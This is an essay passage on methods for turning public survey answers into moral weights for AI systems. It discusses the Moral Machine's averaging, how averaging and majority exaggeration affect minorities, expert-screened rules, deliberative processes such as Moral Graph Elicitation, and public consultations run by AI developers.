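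However, the theorem applies only after people's weights have been averaged, and the averaging treats real disagreement as random error around one average person. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore tested the averaging separately. They simulated a vote among the models of individual people in 3,000 dilemmas and compared the winner with the option that scored highest under the averaged weights. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

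This is good evidence that averaging loses little if the individual models are right, but each visitor gave only about 14 comparisons for a model with 23 features. With so few answers, many different sets of weights can usually explain one person's choices perfectly. In a simulation with 20 invented voters and only ten features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for models fitted to 100. Averaging over a million people will cancel some of these errors, but the Moral Machine test can't show how many because its simulated votes came from the same fitted models.

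### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how often a minority gets its way under this method. They imagine two groups, with identical weights inside each group, and rescale each person's weights to the same overall size. Among the cases where the groups disagree, a group with 30% of the population wins fewer than 30%.

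To see why, picture each group's weights as an arrow. If the dilemmas are spread evenly in every direction, the share of cases on which the groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. At a right angle, they disagree on half of all cases. The average arrow lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's, because the tangent of that angle is 0.3/0.7. The minority wins 23.2/90 of the disputes, or 25.8%. The same calculation for other angles shows that the minority does worst when it disagrees most:

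| Cases on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|
| One in six | 29.6% |
| Half | 25.8% |
| Five in six | 12.5% |

These figures assume that everybody is honest. If people know how the averaging works, the majority can exaggerate. In the right-angle example, it can report weights turned about 25 degrees further away from the minority's, so that the average exactly matches its true view. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this. Whenever the two sides reach an equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing what it reports, the majority wins every dispute. The groups don't need to conspire, since each person only has to know the groups' sizes and where the average will fall.

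Real populations are more varied than two uniform groups, and survey answers about cases are harder to manipulate than direct statements of weights. Moral Machine visitors also had little reason to exaggerate. But if a company announced that a survey would set the penalty for breaking confidences, campaigners would have a reason to exaggerate, and it is safest to assume that some would.

Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in the two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The method that treats the minority proportionally is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights for everybody. A 30% minority then has a 30% chance of winning, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have known about this method for decades, and most dislike it because it leaves too much to chance.

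Freedman tried a milder version in the kidney exchange. Whenever a new patient and donor joined, the software drew a set of weights at random from a distribution fitted to the survey answers. Freedman then ranked each transplant from 1 (highest) to 8 by the priority the drawn weights gave its recipient. Over 50 simulations of five years each, the median rank was 3.24 with randomly drawn weights, 3.66 with a single set of weights and 4.06 when the software ignored patients' characteristics. All three methods matched about the same share of patients.

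The comparison favours the new method because it is the only one designed to satisfy the drawn weights used for the ranking. Those weights also don't belong to any real donor or patient. A better argument for random draws is that they helped unpopular patients. With a single set of weights, the software almost always matched the young, healthy light drinkers, while the random draws spread the transplants more evenly.

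Taking turns makes sense in an exchange that breaks many ties over the years. It would be much harder to defend in an AI assistant that kept one patient's secret and revealed another's in identical circumstances, because the second patient could reasonably ask why, and the draw would be the only reason for the difference.

### Separate weights for separate groups

Another possibility is not to combine everyone. The 2026 method for societies from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sorts people into groups with similar weights and trains a separate policy for each group. The software assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their comparisons, refits the weights, and repeats. To choose the number of groups, it tries to minimise

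(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Representativeness is the share of each person's comparisons that their group's weights predict correctly, averaged across people. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. Adding a group usually improves representativeness, but can lower conciseness if the new group is nearly identical to an existing one.

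The method found four or five groups among simulated firefighters, who had five true sets of weights, and four to six among simulated car users, who had fourteen. Most car users therefore shared a group with people whose weights differed from theirs, although the groups still predicted about nine in ten of their comparisons. In some runs, two groups had different weights but their policies behaved identically.

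Separate policies work well when a choice mostly affects the person whose weights guide it, such as how much speed to give up for a smoother ride. But moral rules usually protect other people. If each passenger's car used that passenger's own penalty for endangering pedestrians, pedestrians would bear risks set by weights they had no part in choosing. For such rules, sorting people into groups does not settle whose weights should apply.

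### Why should anyone accept the result?

Public weights have two advantages over a designer's guess. The people affected by the system get a say in it, and everyone can inspect the result. If a company publishes that its assistant treats a breach of confidence as equal to four lives, a patients' group can object to that number. Noothigattu and colleagues also cite the hope that combining many people's views will cancel out individual moral mistakes and produce better decisions than any one person would make.

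Averaging will not remove a prejudice that most people share, though. The philosophers Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, call it troubling that Moral Machine visitors preferred to save executives over homeless people and fit people over obese ones. They approve of the survey's decision to leave out race and nationality. But in leaving these out, its designers ruled out some opinions in advance, on grounds that did not come from the survey.

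Lazar and Klein mainly object that online quizzes record what people think before they have engaged their judgment, whereas machines should follow our best judgments. They add that a survey does not reveal people's reasons, and that a car's agreement with popular opinion does not justify what it did. They ask us to imagine a human driver defending a fatal choice by citing popular opinion. In their view, the answer to moral disagreement since ancient Greece has been democratic participation, in which people debate and justify their choices to each other.

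The comparison with a driver is a little unfair to surveys. Unlike a driver, who acts alone, a regulator who writes one rule for every car has to choose between conflicting views and can reasonably cite public support as one reason for the choice. But someone injured under the rule could still ask why it was right to put them at risk, and the level of public support would do little to answer that question.

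Many respondents also know too little. Freedman notes that even a representative sample of the public would lack the medical knowledge to allocate kidneys well, and suggests letting experts correct the results. Freedman's sample was not representative, since it consisted of workers on an online job site. Moral Machine visitors also chose to take part. Recruiting at random would fix this, but might include hardly any kidney patients, who have the most at stake.

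Finally, people who answer a survey haven't consented to be governed by its results. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that the Moral Machine was originally meant to understand how people decide, and that their own project began when they realised the data could also be used to automate decisions. Visitors who thought they were taking part in a study then had their answers treated as votes. Even people who know a survey's purpose can't consent on behalf of a pedestrian who never saw it.

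Elections also bind people who didn't vote, so a lack of individual consent doesn't by itself deprive the weights of authority. However, voters know beforehand what they are deciding, can hear arguments from both sides, and can reverse the decision later, while courts protect people who lose. The organisers of a weight survey could provide some of these protections by announcing what the weights will control, publishing arguments and results, and giving people a way to challenge a weight that harms them.

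### Rules that no majority can outweigh

Germany set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, and its guidelines are one example of what such protection might look like. They prohibit any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Under that rule, the car's score cannot include a preference for saving the young, no matter how many people hold that preference or how consistently they hold it.

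The commission was less clear about whether the number of people harmed should count. Its guidelines prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but state that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". They also forbid those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. A later explanation of the guidelines adds that a car can't be programmed to save its driver unconditionally, but it can't put the driver's wellbeing last either.

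In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) call these statements inconclusive. They find this understandable, because every answer to such a trade-off is defensible, none is ideal, and choosing one is a large responsibility for a small group of experts. The commission's guidelines are therefore firm on the points that few people dispute but vague on the trade-offs for which a designer needs a weight.

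### Experts choose the features, the public breaks the ties

To fill this gap, Awad and colleagues propose that experts decide which features may count. Where the experts can't agree on how to trade those features off, researchers build dilemmas from them, put the dilemmas to the public and take the majority answer to each. The researchers then use inductive logic programming, in which software searches for logical rules that fit all the majority answers. A machine can follow the resulting rules and a person can read them.

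In one example, a care robot's patient refuses medication, and the robot must either accept this or notify a doctor. Each action gets a whole number for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. Under the learned rule, the robot should notify the doctor if this is at least one unit better at preventing harm, or if it brings at least two units of extra benefit and reduces the patient's autonomy by no more than one unit. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule never lets benefit alone justify a loss of autonomy greater than one unit.

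Awad and colleagues tried the method on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, with about 15,500 answers from about 1,200 people. In all 16, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally, including eight where saving one law-abiding person meant killing two jaywalkers. A rule based only on legality would have matched every majority verdict, but the software's rule also has conditions on how many women, men and children each option spares.

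None of those extra conditions was necessary, and a car that followed them would make the kind of distinction the German guidelines prohibit. Awad and colleagues don't defend these features as policy, and under their proposal experts could remove them. The example supports the argument for inspectable weights and rules, since anyone who reads the rule can see the problem. But it also shows that a procedure can add considerations the public's answers did not require.

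A second algorithm was supposed to state the policy more clearly, but according to the published table, the researchers ran it on verdicts they had invented for an earlier demonstration, not on the visitors' answers. The resulting conditions are so loose that both options in the first dilemma satisfy them.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' choice of features can also be biased. They suggest that citizens could propose features and experts could screen them, but leave the details for later. The majority vote on each dilemma raises the same worry about minorities as before, and the main protection for minorities is expert oversight.

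### Adding deliberation

The ethicists Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane give survey results a smaller role. In a 2021 paper on controversial technologies, they propose "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", a deliberative process for finding coherence among public attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. Public attitudes count for more where there is reasonable moral disagreement than where there is an ethical consensus. This gives policymakers a principled reason to use some of the Moral Machine's results and disregard others.

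In the invented survey about secrets, keeping a business secret counted as much as saving one life, and keeping a medical secret as much as saving three. A deliberating panel would look for a principle that explains the difference. They might decide that patients need more protection because they can't get treatment without revealing private facts. If they found no good explanation, they would revise one of the weights. This could correct prejudices that averaging leaves in place, but two panels using the same survey could reasonably reach different weights, so the result depends heavily on who is on the panel.

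In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose Moral Graph Elicitation, a deliberation process designed to involve many more people. It starts with a question a chatbot might get, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviews each participant about what the chatbot should consider when answering. If someone replies with a slogan, GPT-4 asks what good thing lies behind it. The interview produces a "values card", a short list of what to pay attention to in that situation.

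Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another, and say whether that person became wiser. If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. They then select the winning values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A value gets more credit when people judged it wiser than another highly ranked value, so the result doesn't depend only on the number of direct votes.

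Klingefjord and colleagues tested this on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and together they produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. The arrows formed only one small cycle, in which each value was judged wiser than the last.

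The process may also bring out the values of people with relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one value in one scenario.

An impressive number of people accepted the result on such divisive topics, but some of their agreement may have come from GPT-4, which the researchers instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not measure it. A control group could read stories in which the same people change values in the opposite direction. If majorities called those changes wise too, the arrows would mostly reflect how GPT-4 wrote the stories.

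The participants also judged a map of values rather than a chatbot's behaviour, because no chatbot had been trained on the map yet. Nor does the map show how much of one value to give up for another. It might show that protecting someone's trust is wiser than following a script when they are in distress, but not how much harm would justify breaking that trust. Where people's values form a cycle or no wiser value reconciles them, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models for different groups or an ordinary vote.

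### Are preferences the wrong target?

All these procedures start from what people prefer or value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, whether one user's or all of humanity's. The theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are morally acceptable, and rational people need not behave as if they were maximising a single score. The paper proposes instead that each system follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on those standards.

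*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that in pairwise comparisons of chatbot replies, raters judge how well each reply meets the standards for that kind of reply, which may have little to do with what they or the eventual users want. The paper also objects that training on these comparisons fixes people's judgments at the time of the survey, while norms and circumstances keep changing.

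It helps to mention the role in the question, because "What should a medical assistant do?" may get different answers from "Which option is better?" and is closer to what a designer needs to know. But role standards also conflict. People who negotiate a confidentiality standard for medical assistants still have to decide how serious a danger must be before the assistant may warn someone. They might settle on a phrase such as "serious harm" instead of a number, but software that scores its options will then need an interpretation of the phrase, which will imply a weight.

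The objection therefore affects who should set the weight, and on what grounds, more than whether one is needed. Stakeholders could negotiate over a list of concrete cases, and researchers could then find the range of weights that reproduces their decisions. If no weight reproduced them, the group would know that its standard needed a different form.

### What developers have asked the public

AI companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic used Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's, to help a group of Americans write principles for a chatbot. Statements with broad support across groups that usually disagree were more likely to make the final list. Klingefjord and colleagues, whose project had OpenAI's support, complain that this favours vague statements, such as "The AI should always do the right thing" and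 "The AI should be fun."

In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible chatbot replies. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and changed some passages where the two differed.

Participants in both exercises helped decide which principles the documents contain and how to word them, but they did not set how much of one principle to give up for another. In Anthropic's method, a language model judges which of two replies better follows the principles, and those judgments are used to train the chatbot. When two principles conflict, the judging model determines their relative weights, which the public never sees.
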